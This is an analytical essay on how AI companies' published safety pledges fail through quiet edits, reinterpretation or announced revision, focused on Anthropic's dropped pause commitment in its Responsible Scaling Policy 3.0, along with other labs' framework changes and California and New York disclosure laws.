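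It still does well on the four tests. "AI progress" more naturally means the overall rate than the productivity of researchers. The ambiguity came from readers rather than from a company trying to avoid its commitment, and Anthropic fixed it about five weeks after publishing the policy. The threshold also remained binding, since Anthropic told investors seven months later that the threshold had been met.

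One of Anthropic's changes deserved more attention. It replaced the baseline for comparing progress, which had been the years 2018 to 2024, with the rate Anthropic would expect "in the absence of significant AI contributions" to AI research. Outsiders can study a historical period, but the new baseline is Anthropic's own estimate of something that did not happen. In its summary, Anthropic described the edit as a clearer definition and did not mention the new baseline, so readers had to find it in the redline.

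### The case for letting companies interpret

The best argument for the companies is that no text covers every case, so someone has to interpret it. OpenAI wrote its framework in April 2025 for models that did not exist yet, and it could not have known which combinations of abilities would arrive first. A company that followed every sentence literally would sometimes hold back a harmless product or release a dangerous one that the text did not cover.

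Even the companies' critics sometimes concede that a term is open to interpretation. After the Hugging Face breach, Johnston thought a plain reading put OpenAI's models at the Critical level. But he told Nolan that the wording left room for dispute, because one version of the threshold requires a model to develop exploits "of all severity levels". It was unclear whether the flaws used in the breach were severe enough, or whether a model would have to gain deep control of an operating system. Johnston's concession was fair, and it is more convincing because he was arguing the other side.

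So companies will have to interpret their pledges, but they usually do it alone and with a product waiting to be released. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal group makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI's leaders appoint that group and can act without it. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to resolve such a dispute before a release. She also quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, as saying that its old framework created an "enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result, but the pressure makes it hard for outsiders to trust an interpretation that suits the company.

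When a contract term is ambiguous, courts often read it against the party that wrote it, since that party could have been clearer. If OpenAI had applied this rule to itself, it would have put the misalignment safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, or limited the model's internal use, until it published a corrected clause.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had replaced some provisional tests without updating its policy, although the policy only arguably required an update. It listed the episode among the ways it had fallen short, rather than deciding that no update was required and saying nothing. It also wrote that in future it intended to "proactively clarify policy ambiguities". The episode was minor, so the strict reading had few consequences for the company.

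A rule like this puts careful companies at a disadvantage. The more precise a company's pledges are, the more often someone can catch it in an ambiguity, while a competitor that only says what it "may" do is never caught. But the disadvantage is limited, because a company that finds an unclear clause can rewrite it openly. OpenAI explained what it meant about long-range autonomy in one sentence, which it could have published in November, when it first warned that a High model was coming.

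## Announced revisions and whether openness excuses them

When a company announces that it is revising a pledge, the old promise still fails, but nobody has to compare archived pages to find out. Some announcements are much more useful than others, and four marks help to grade them:

1. Lead time: does the notice come before the change takes effect, so that people can object or make other plans?
2. Loss: does it name the promise that the company is dropping or weakening?
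3. Reasons: does it explain why?
4. Redline: does it come with one, so that readers can check the company's summary?

Without the second mark, the change is a quiet edit. The other three affect how good the revision is. Stated reasons help people predict what will happen next. If a company says it dropped a promise because its competitors won't match it, it may drop its other demanding promises for the same reason.

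Anthropic explicitly acknowledged dropping a commitment in a change log entry dated March 2025: "We have decided not to maintain a commitment to define ASL-N+1 evaluations" (ASL-N+1 means the safety level above the current one). This is the promise about ASL-4 that Obsolete found missing two months later. The entry makes it more likely that Anthropic had announced the withdrawal before it released Claude Opus 4, although few casual readers would have understood the entry.

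### The pause commitment before and after version 3.0

The best-known announced revision came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic stopped promising to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. The 2023 policy, which Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not comply with its own safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until that revision, still opened by describing the policy as such a public commitment.

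According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. From the second version on, the exception was wider, and Anthropic could loosen its restrictions if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

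Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the general promise with narrower ones, most of them in an appendix on competitors:

| Situation | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safeguards are not ready for a model's capabilities | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause; the strictest safeguards become recommendations for the whole industry |
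| A competitor goes ahead without comparable safeguards | Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act | Anthropic may go ahead, but must explain itself in a Risk Report if it relies on the comparison with competitors when industry-wide risk is high |
| Anthropic is clearly ahead with a "highly capable" model | The general promise to pause applied | Delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until Anthropic loses its lead |
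| All competitors with such models can show that they are safe | The general promise to pause applied | Match or exceed their safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | No equivalent | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model was one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. If the comparison with competitors plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report.

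The two remaining promises to delay do not cover what is probably the most likely case, in which Anthropic has close competitors and at least one of them is careless or secretive. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Suppose Anthropic has four close competitors, and each independently has a 70% chance of being able to show Anthropic that it is safe. All four can do so about 24% of the time, and in the other 76% Anthropic has not promised to delay.

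GovAI describes Anthropic's revision as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from a high level of protection and let itself go lower if others did not keep up. Now it starts from a lower level and promises to go higher if others do, or if it has a clear lead. It did not weaken any safeguards already in place.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic argued in its announcement that the old policy had worked in some ways. It had pushed the company to build better defences, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would convince governments and competitors to act, but this had not happened.

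Unclear test results were part of the problem. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high, and even a large laboratory trial left the question open. More powerful models are available by the time such trials finish. Meanwhile, American politics had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

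Anthropic also doubted that one company could meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited the research organisation RAND, which wrote that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined its higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

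Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, put the argument about competition more bluntly. He told TIME, in a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". He also denied that the company was making a U-turn. That is hard to accept, because Anthropic had promised to pause in almost all circumstances, and its promise now depends mostly on what other companies do.

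Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, is the most detailed defence. Karnofsky thought the old policy was distorting the company's judgment by putting it under pressure to find that its models lacked the capabilities that would cross a threshold, or that its safeguards were on track. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then, except by pausing, possibly for years, or restricting them so heavily that the effect would be similar. He therefore thought declaring a threshold crossed would badly hurt the company, with little public benefit because the evidence of danger would not persuade outsiders.

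Anthropic's policy page shows how close one such judgment was. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 then removed that threshold, along with the promise to make a case that misalignment risks were acceptable once a model crossed it. This supports Karnofsky's account of the pressure, but it also means that Anthropic dropped a requirement it was close to triggering. (In fairness, it had published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway.)

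He also thought that goals work better when a company can reach them, just as a runner will probably go faster trying to beat a personal record than trying to beat the world record. Anthropic's new Roadmap sets goals the company can reach.

### GovAI and the critics

Researchers at GovAI first reacted rather negatively to the rewrite, then warmed to it. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and actually pause, keep it and use the exception when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third, partly because the second would tempt Anthropic to argue that its models added little to the existing risk. But Anthropic still has that temptation under version 3.0, because it can also justify going ahead by comparing itself with others. Version 3.0 does at least require Anthropic to acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms, even if competitors' models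 are just as dangerous.

They still had serious concerns. They thought that Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pause commitment, and that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks. They also pointed out that Anthropic could have made some promises that were easy to keep regardless of what its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

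Karnofsky considered and rejected another option, in which Anthropic would have drafted the new policy but held it back until it needed the exception. He thought employees would then have had two incompatible plans to follow, and that a last-minute switch would teach other companies to scrap their promises as soon as they became inconvenient. The second objection is stronger, since the company could have told staff which plan governed their daily work. But an early switch may teach other companies much the same lesson.

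Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reporting, but he told TIME he worried that without a fixed point at which development has to stop, danger could rise slowly and never set off an alarm. Anthropic might describe each small increase honestly in its Risk Reports without any single report clearly justifying a halt.

Mowshowitz was harsher about the broken promise than about the new policy. He thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it would not keep its word, and thought this showed more integrity than breaking the promise silently or changing the policy just before a release. He also wrote that almost nobody wanted Anthropic to pause purely because it had once said it would. But he thought the company should bear the consequences of making a promise it was not going to keep.

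### Grading Anthropic's notice

Anthropic published its announcement on the day version 3.0 took effect, which is just early enough to count as notice but gave the public no time to object. But Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, wrote that staff had wide access to early discussion of a similar policy from January 2025, and to near-final drafts for at least three months. When Anthropic changed its usage policy later in 2026, it gave customers five weeks' notice.

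Anthropic disclosed the loss in the policy itself, but its announcement never mentions pausing. The announcement describes the central change as separating the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry, which makes the change sound organizational. According to the policy, the previous version committed Anthropic to acceptable risk levels whatever other developers did, and the company no longer commits to this alone. Karnofsky was much clearer and called the move away from implied pauses the biggest change in the document, but he was speaking only for himself, so his post does not count as the company's notice. GovAI also found that radiological and nuclear risks had disappeared from the policy without explanation. Such omissions are common in summaries of long rewrites.

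Anthropic gave its reasons fully, and in enough detail for people to disagree with them.

Anthropic did much worse by not providing a redline, and its change log was little help. The entry for the October 2024 rewrite describes eleven changes under separate headings, while the entry for version 3.0 describes none and links to the announcement. Anthropic promises in the same document to record the differences between versions in the change log, and a link to a post that does not mention pausing barely satisfies that promise.

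### What happened next

In November, less than nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic found that it had met its threshold for automated research. According to GovAI, version 3.0 took the wording of that threshold from the way Anthropic previously measured its highest research threshold, one of those that Karnofsky expected to force a pause or slowdown. Anthropic revised the definition between version 3.0 and the finding, which it based on models it expected to build, so it isn't clear that the old policy would have stopped it in November. But Anthropic dropped the promise not long before keeping it was likely to become very expensive.

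The finding also gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about honesty. Anthropic declared the threshold met under the new policy, when the old one would have given it a strong reason to delay. This is weak evidence, because AI had also advanced a good deal by then and, as Zinner notes, the statement was in an amendment to the company's prospectus, where leaving out something important can lead to lawsuits.

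Then, on 30 November, Dario Amodei announced the pause in general releases of new advanced models. Eadicicco reports that it is meant to let safety and security measures keep up with development, which is close to the purpose of the promise Anthropic had dropped. The pause is narrower, since it covers only releases, while the old promise also covered training, and Anthropic can presumably end it at any time. Mowshowitz had written in April that he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. By early December it was too soon to tell whether this pause would qualify.

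### Revisions at other companies

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on software for analysing military drone footage, Google published a set of AI principles with a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In February 2025 Google replaced the principles with a version that had no such list. Google instead promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Those commitments might still rule out some weapons, but they do not ban any category of them.

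Google published a blog post with the new principles, in which two executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead it. They did not mention weapons or surveillance. Readers of the original 2018 post could find the new text through a note that Google had updated its principles, but they had to work out for themselves what was missing. Because Google gave only a general reason for the change and did not say what it had removed, this was a quiet edit despite the blog post.

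OpenAI did better with its April 2025 clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system. It told readers about the clause directly and set conditions for using it. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

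This clause is narrower than Anthropic's version 3.0, because a competitor has to act before OpenAI can use it. The last condition also stops two companies with the same clause from repeatedly lowering their standards in response to each other, since neither could set lower standards than the other. But both could lower their standards in response to a third company that had no such rule. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

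The *AI Safety Index* accused Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" in 2026. Google DeepMind presented its looser threshold as a sharper one, whereas Meta's change log was clear to anyone who found it. Despite this clearer notice, Meta's change may well be worse in substance, because it lets the company release models it had promised to hold back.

Some revisions strengthen a policy. In November 2026 OpenAI announced stricter rules, including one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. These changes break no promise, so giving notice of them matters less. Companies need some right to amend their pledges so that they can make improvements like these.

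### Whether open revision wrongs anyone

A company that revises a pledge openly can argue that it has not broken its word or wronged anyone, because readers knew it had reserved the right to amend the policy and it used that right in public. Karnofsky makes part of this argument when he points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

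Philosophers usually hold that only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. If a woman promises to drive a friend to the airport, she can't get out of it by announcing that she has changed her mind, because only the friend can let her off. T. M. Scanlon's version of this rule, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), is that someone who deliberately leads another person to count on an act must normally do it unless that person agrees otherwise.

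Anthropic made its promise to the public, including employees, investors and lawmakers who might have relied on it. Its board approved the change, but the board is part of the company that made the promise, and nobody could consent for the public. The company therefore can't say that the public released it from the promise, and has to say instead that the promise was conditional from the start, like an offer to drive someone to the airport "unless I tell you otherwise".

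Anthropic reserved the right to amend its policy through a general procedure, and the policy also had a separate exception for reckless competitors. The exception had a condition, and using it would have obliged Anthropic to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government for regulation. In version 3.0, Anthropic did not claim that this condition had been met. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others press on, "has not yet arisen". It used the general procedure to drop a promise that it had said it would relax only in particular circumstances. Its rules allowed this, but a reader of the exception could reasonably have expected more protection.

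The claim that readers knew is weaker. Karnofsky admits that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that". An Anthropic spokesperson had told Obsolete in 2025 that the company could not simply update the policy "at any time". Sarah Myers West, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, understood the policy to mean that Anthropic would stop building systems it could not control.

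Anthropic employees had encouraged that impression. Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that Anthropic staff told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. This is his account of private conversations, but some of the evidence is public. When someone complained online that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and quoted the commitment. He later said he had been explaining what the conditions were, not promising that they would never change.

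Hubinger's explanation is plausible, since the original complaint was about clarity. Even Thomas thinks critics have taken that exchange out of context. But he concedes that much of the original text and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented the commitments as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgment and includes himself among those responsible. His admission is better evidence than either side's reading of one exchange, because he is an employee and it goes against his own interest.

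Anthropic used its right openly on the day of the change, but its conduct over the year before is harder to judge. Karnofsky had been pushing for the rewrite for about a year, and during that time, in May 2025, Anthropic published version 2.2 with the public commitment still at the top. A company can't announce every idea its staff discuss, and Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the final changes only "very recently". Still, some people inside the company had good reason to doubt that the promise would last while outsiders were relying on it.

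Even full disclosure could have left some readers worse off. A researcher who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment can resign but can't recover the years spent there. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic quoted by Mowshowitz, argued that Anthropic had used its commitments to recruit people worried about safety and to make the case for voluntary rules when governments were more open to strict ones. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment but disagreed about regulation, saying the aim had been to make such rules easier to pass into law by showing that they worked. There are few well-documented examples of people who changed their plans because of the pledge, so it is hard to say how much harm the revision did.

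The defence only partly succeeds. Anthropic was probably allowed to change its policy, and it may have been right to, but it had led people to expect more than it was prepared to deliver. It still owes those people something, if only a clear admission. Karnofsky and Thomas have made that admission as individuals. Anthropic's announcement discusses the policy's shortcomings at length but does not acknowledge that the company gave people a misleading impression.

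### Whether a revocable promise binds anyone

If a company can withdraw a promise whenever it likes, perhaps it never promised anything. Thomas Hobbes argued similarly in *Leviathan* (1651) that a ruler who can repeal the law is not subject to it, because "he that is bound to himself only is not bound". Mowshowitz draws the same conclusion about Anthropic. He writes that there are now only statements of intent, and thinks the company should say it is "intending" to do things rather than "committed" to them.

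A promise can restrain a company even if the company can revoke it. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models as hard to misuse for chemical and biological weapons without something very like the old policy. The work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and a public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate. Rewriting the policy also took a long time and lost Anthropic a good deal of trust.

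But that restraint has a limit, because a company will tend to keep a revocable promise only as long as keeping it hurts the business less than revoking it would. Anthropic could afford to build better filters, so it did. Pausing for years while competitors caught up would have hurt it far more than a few weeks of bad press. A revocable promise is therefore most likely to fail when keeping it would do the company the most harm, and for a promise to pause, that may also be when the danger from AI is greatest.

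Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that it is bad to loosen a commitment. Mowshowitz answers that public anger was what held companies to their commitments. If nobody minded, companies could drop any promise whenever they had a decent excuse. But if people get as angry about open revisions as about secret ones, companies will learn to keep quiet. It seems best to criticise both, but to criticise secret revisions much more harshly.

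Announcing a revision also lets other people respond. Employees can object or leave, customers can go elsewhere, and lawmakers can decide that voluntary promises are not enough. After readers questioned the wording of version 3.0, Anthropic added within six weeks that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. By July, it had added to the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases its promises did not cover. This is still not a promise to pause, but critics got the new wording because they could read and discuss the revised policy.

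They could respond only after the change had taken effect, though. A company that promised 90 days' notice before weakening its policy would be bound by the existing text for at least 90 days, and it would have to give the same notice before shortening the notice period. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it can withdraw any of its safety promises on the day it tells the public.

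## Features of a pledge that should predict how it fails

The form of a pledge seems to affect how it fails. Anthropic's promise to pause was in a numbered policy that critics had studied for more than two years, so the company could hardly have dropped it in secret. OpenAI's ban on military uses was a line on a web page, and the company deleted the line without telling anyone. The two companies may differ in candour, but that probably isn't the whole explanation, because Anthropic has also edited a web page without notice and OpenAI has also announced revisions to its safety framework.

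The hypothesis is that when a pledge fails, its features help predict whether it lapses silently, is reinterpreted or is openly revised. The relevant features are ones an outsider can check before the pledge fails, such as where the company published it and whether it set a date.

This claim is about how a pledge fails if it does fail, and doesn't imply that a pledge with some feature is more likely to fail. In a hypothetical example, 100 pledges are on ordinary web pages and 100 are in versioned policies. Ten of the web pledges fail, six of them by quiet edit, and 40 of the policy pledges fail, eight of them by quiet edit. The policies have more quiet edits in total, but the odds that a failure was a quiet edit are six times as high for the web pledges (6 to 4, compared with 8 to 32).

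### Five features and their mechanisms

| Feature of the pledge | Most likely mode of failure | What would count against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| It is on a page without version numbers or a change log | Quiet edit | Companies usually announce changes to such pages, or weaken versioned documents without notice just as often |
| It sets a fixed date | Unannounced non-performance, usually lateness | Companies usually announce a delay before the date passes |
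| A key term is undefined, and the company decides when it applies | Reinterpretation | Companies usually rewrite or ignore vague terms, or they adopt weak readings of precise terms just as often |
| It sets a precise and closely watched condition that is costly to meet | Announced revision | Companies usually wait until the condition applies, then ignore it or argue that it doesn't |
| The law requires the company to publish changes | Announced revision in place of quiet edit | Silent changes are as common in documents the law covers as in similar ones it doesn't |

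One person can edit a pledge on a web page in a few minutes. Announcing the edit takes longer, usually needs more people's approval and invites criticism, so even if nobody wants secrecy, the change will go unannounced unless someone makes an effort. A version number helps a little, because whoever changes 2.1 to 2.2 will probably feel obliged to add a note.

Pledges with deadlines should also tend to lapse silently. The staff responsible keep expecting to finish next week, so there is never an obvious day to announce a delay. An announcement would also draw attention to a delay that many people would have missed, whereas a late company can usually end the matter by publishing the document. Because a missed date is easy to spot, a company could decide to admit it, but this pressure is probably weak, since being late does companies little harm.

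A company can reinterpret a vague pledge more easily than it can revise one. If it can argue that a release was not "major", it doesn't need to change the text, ask its board for approval or admit that it has dropped anything, and it can make the argument on launch day. It also matters who decides what the pledge means. Courts often apply undefined terms like "reasonable", but they don't let the party that would benefit from a loose reading choose it.

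A pledge with a burdensome condition should fail by announced revision if its wording is precise and people are watching closely. The burden gives the company a reason not to comply, precise wording makes it hard to claim compliance on a weaker reading, and close attention makes silence risky. The company can then either admit a breach or revise the pledge. A revision upsets people once, but an admitted breach leaves the promise in place, so the company may have to make the same embarrassing admission with its next model.

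Many pledges have several of these features, and the predictions can conflict. When a pledge is both vague and burdensome, reinterpretation should usually win because it is easier than a public revision. We should therefore expect a company to revise a burdensome pledge openly mainly when it can't plausibly claim to be keeping it. This prediction is fairly risky because every open withdrawal of a promise that the company could have explained away is evidence against the prediction.

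None of the five features predicts an admitted breach. A duty to review compliance and publish the results might predict one, since Anthropic's best-known admissions came from a review of its first year under its policy. But so few cases are known that this is little better than a guess.

### Mahoney and Thelen on institutional change

The closest existing theory comes from political science. In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen try to explain how laws, public services and other institutions change slowly. Their opening example is Britain's House of Lords, which the early Labour Party wanted to abolish. Governments instead altered it piece by piece, cutting its powers in 1911, adding members appointed for life in 1958, and removing most of the hereditary members around 2000.

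Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four kinds of change:

- **Displacement:** new rules replace the old ones, either suddenly or over time.
- **Layering:** people add new rules to the old ones, or alongside them. For example, a government keeps its neighbourhood schools but offers parents vouchers to use elsewhere, which may gradually weaken the neighbourhood schools.
- **Drift:** the rules stay the same, but their effect changes because circumstances have changed and nobody has updated them. Japan's ruling party long benefited from not giving growing cities more seats in parliament.
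- **Conversion:** the rules stay the same, but people interpret and apply them in a new way. France passed laws in 1981 to strengthen trade unions, and employers used ambiguities in them to promote company-level bodies that competed with the unions.

Two conditions predict how a pledge will fail: whether defenders of the existing rules can veto changes, and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing those rules.

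| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong veto** | Layering | Drift |
| **Weak veto** | Displacement | Conversion |

Defenders with a strong veto can stop others from replacing a rule or putting it to a new use, but they can't necessarily stop people from adding something beside it, and they often can't make anyone keep a neglected rule up to date. Discretion matters because drift and conversion both need a gap between the wording of a rule and how people apply it. Without that gap, anyone who wants change has to add to the rule or replace it.

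Almost nobody outside an AI company can veto a change to its pledges, so most pledges belong in the bottom row. For that row, the theory predicts that companies will replace precise pledges and reinterpret vague ones. Both are among the five predictions above, and it is encouraging that a theory about parliaments and pension schemes also leads to them.

Mahoney and Thelen also link each kind of change to a type of actor. Conversion is typical of "opportunists", who use whatever openings they find, without defending the rules or trying to abolish them. This seems to fit a company that decides, when it launches a model, that an inconvenient clause doesn't cover it. But the types depend partly on whether an actor wants to preserve the rules, and outsiders rarely know whether a company does.

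### Where the theory does not fit

The four kinds of change match the five modes of failure only loosely. Conversion is close to reinterpretation. An announced revision is usually displacement, but it can also be layering, as when OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system.

Drift can weaken a promise even when the company keeps it, which distinguishes drift from unannounced non-performance. The two look alike because in both cases the text stands while people neglect it. For example, OpenAI promised a fixed amount of computing power to one research problem, and that amount would be a shrinking share of a growing supply even if OpenAI kept its word. By contrast, xAI missed its deadline for a safety framework without any drift in what the deadline meant.

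Mahoney and Thelen classify a change by what happens to the old rules and whether new ones appear, not by whether the public was told. Under their theory, a company that deletes a promise has displaced a rule, whether it announces the deletion or keeps it secret.

This probably matters less for the institutions they study. A parliament can't normally repeal a law without publishing the repeal, and the people who lose from it have good reason to notice. An AI company writes and interprets its own pledge and controls the page it appears on, and most of the people the pledge protects will never read it.

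The veto also needs a substitute for AI pledges, because critics can't block a change to a company's policy. If they find out about it, though, they can punish the company by complaining to journalists or discouraging people from working there. It may therefore be more useful to ask whether anyone is watching. A company that wants to escape a precise pledge is likely to announce the change if people are watching and to edit the pledge quietly if they aren't. This prediction goes beyond Mahoney and Thelen, so their evidence doesn't support it.

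They also warn against expecting too much from precise wording. In their view, no rule can cover every situation, and even formal rules stay open to dispute. xAI's limit on lying was a plain percentage, but the company still argued that it did not apply to a coding model.

### How much discretion current frameworks leave

If vague terms lead to reinterpretation, current safety frameworks leave plenty of room for it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gave each company between 0% and 100% on each criterion, with more credit for a firm "we will" than for "we may consider".

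Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have reached 51%, so the difficulty of writing firm commitments about a new technology leaves much of the gap unexplained.

Companies also lost marks for subjects they left out, such as how they would look for risks that nobody had thought of yet, so an 18% score doesn't mean that 82% of a framework is discretionary. The results on individual criteria are more useful. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and most relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them. Yet nine of the twelve scored at least 50% on setting out how they decide whether to develop or release a model. The frameworks therefore specify who decides much better than they specify the standard that person should apply,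 and this combination should lead to reinterpretation.

Few companies described anyone who could overrule a self-serving interpretation of their pledges. Stelling and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Naver clearly gave a board committee responsibility for AI risk. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audits. G42 and Anthropic firmly committed to outside reviews of their compliance, but Anthropic limited its review to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Its reviewer could confirm that the right executive had approved a release, but not that the executive's interpretation of "acceptable" was sensible.

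Discretion can also come from the verb. A weak verb can leave a lab with no pledge to break, whereas a vague noun makes reinterpretation more likely. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework stated that the company's safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google could have argued about what counted as an update under the old wording, but the new wording allows it to make no update at all.

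Google DeepMind also removed names and details. Version 2.0 listed three internal councils that might review the company's decisions, and version 3.0 refers to an "appropriate governance function". Version 3.0 also replaced a list of the evidence the company would monitor after release with the general phrase "post-market monitoring". Revisions like these can change how a pledge is likely to fail next time, because a company that makes its terms vaguer has less need to rewrite them later.

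Stelling and colleagues scored the text of the frameworks, not the companies' conduct, so a careful company that publishes little may score poorly. Their organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. They assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework, and Anthropic and the other large developers have since updated theirs, so the individual scores are out of date. The pattern of named decision-makers and loose standards may well have lasted longer.

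### Legal duties to publish changes

California has the most direct rule on revising a framework. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer that makes a "material modification" to "clearly and conspicuously publish" the modified framework and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The rule covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must also review their frameworks at least once a year.

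The New York State Senate (2026) used almost the same sentence in its amendment to the RAISE Act, New York's law on advanced AI. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, leaving $1 million for a company's first violation and $3 million for any later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

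The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) calls on signatories to include a change log with every update to their frameworks, giving the version number, the date, and how and why the text changed. Signatories must also give the EU's AI Office the updated framework within five business days. METR's (2025) outline of a framework based on the code includes a section for the change log.

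But the code is voluntary. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the code is meant to help companies meet their existing obligations under the EU's AI Act without creating new ones. Signatories only sometimes have to publish their frameworks, and even then a summary is enough. Regulators can use a change log that only they can read, but it doesn't tell the public when a framework changes.

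The US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 warning covers many more companies but a narrower set of promises. The agency warned that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it loosens its data practices, such as by starting to train AI on customers' data, and tells them only by quietly rewriting its terms or privacy policy after the fact. This was the agency's view of existing consumer law and did not create a duty to announce changes to a safety framework. A company that quietly dropped a promise to test its models might still have deceived its customers, but that case would be harder to make than one about customers' data.

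These rules should make quiet edits rarer in the documents they cover, because a company that hides a change now risks a penalty as well as bad press. But the effect may be small, because California's law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025). In practice, the company decides first whether a change is material, and the attorney general may never look at it. Because the company interprets this undefined term itself, the duty to publish changes should tend to fail by reinterpretation. Google DeepMind, for example, could say that replacing a numerical threshold with "historical rates" merely made a definition more precise.

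Neither state requires a company to publish the old text or mark the differences. A company could announce a long rewrite and justify it in general terms without mentioning several of the promises it weakened. A court might decide that such an announcement did not justify "that modification", but no court seems to have ruled on the point. The laws may therefore do more to stop companies from secretly replacing a whole document than from leaving changes out of a summary.

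These laws also cover only part of what companies promise. California's law covers catastrophic risks, meaning single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A ban on military customers or a promise about advertising would normally fall outside it, and companies tend to put such promises on the pages that are easiest to edit.

### Anthropic's second framework

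A company can also limit its legal duties by choosing which document they cover. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to have a framework, but this doesn't have to be the developer's most demanding policy. In December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework. It said this would be its framework for SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would "remain our voluntary safety policy".

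Gallagher objects that Anthropic's new compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Stelling and colleagues also seem to have found it thinner than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which they chose to score because it was "more comprehensive". So Anthropic committed itself to less about each risk, although the framework puts more risks under the law, including cyberattacks and, according to a July 2026 update by Anthropic, harmful manipulation. The voluntary policy has no threshold for either.

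Anthropic says its voluntary policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where this "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the legal requirements. This distinction is reasonable, because if every ambitious promise carried a possible $1 million penalty, a cautious lawyer would advise the company to make fewer of them, and the public might get only a thin document without the detailed one that now accompanies it.

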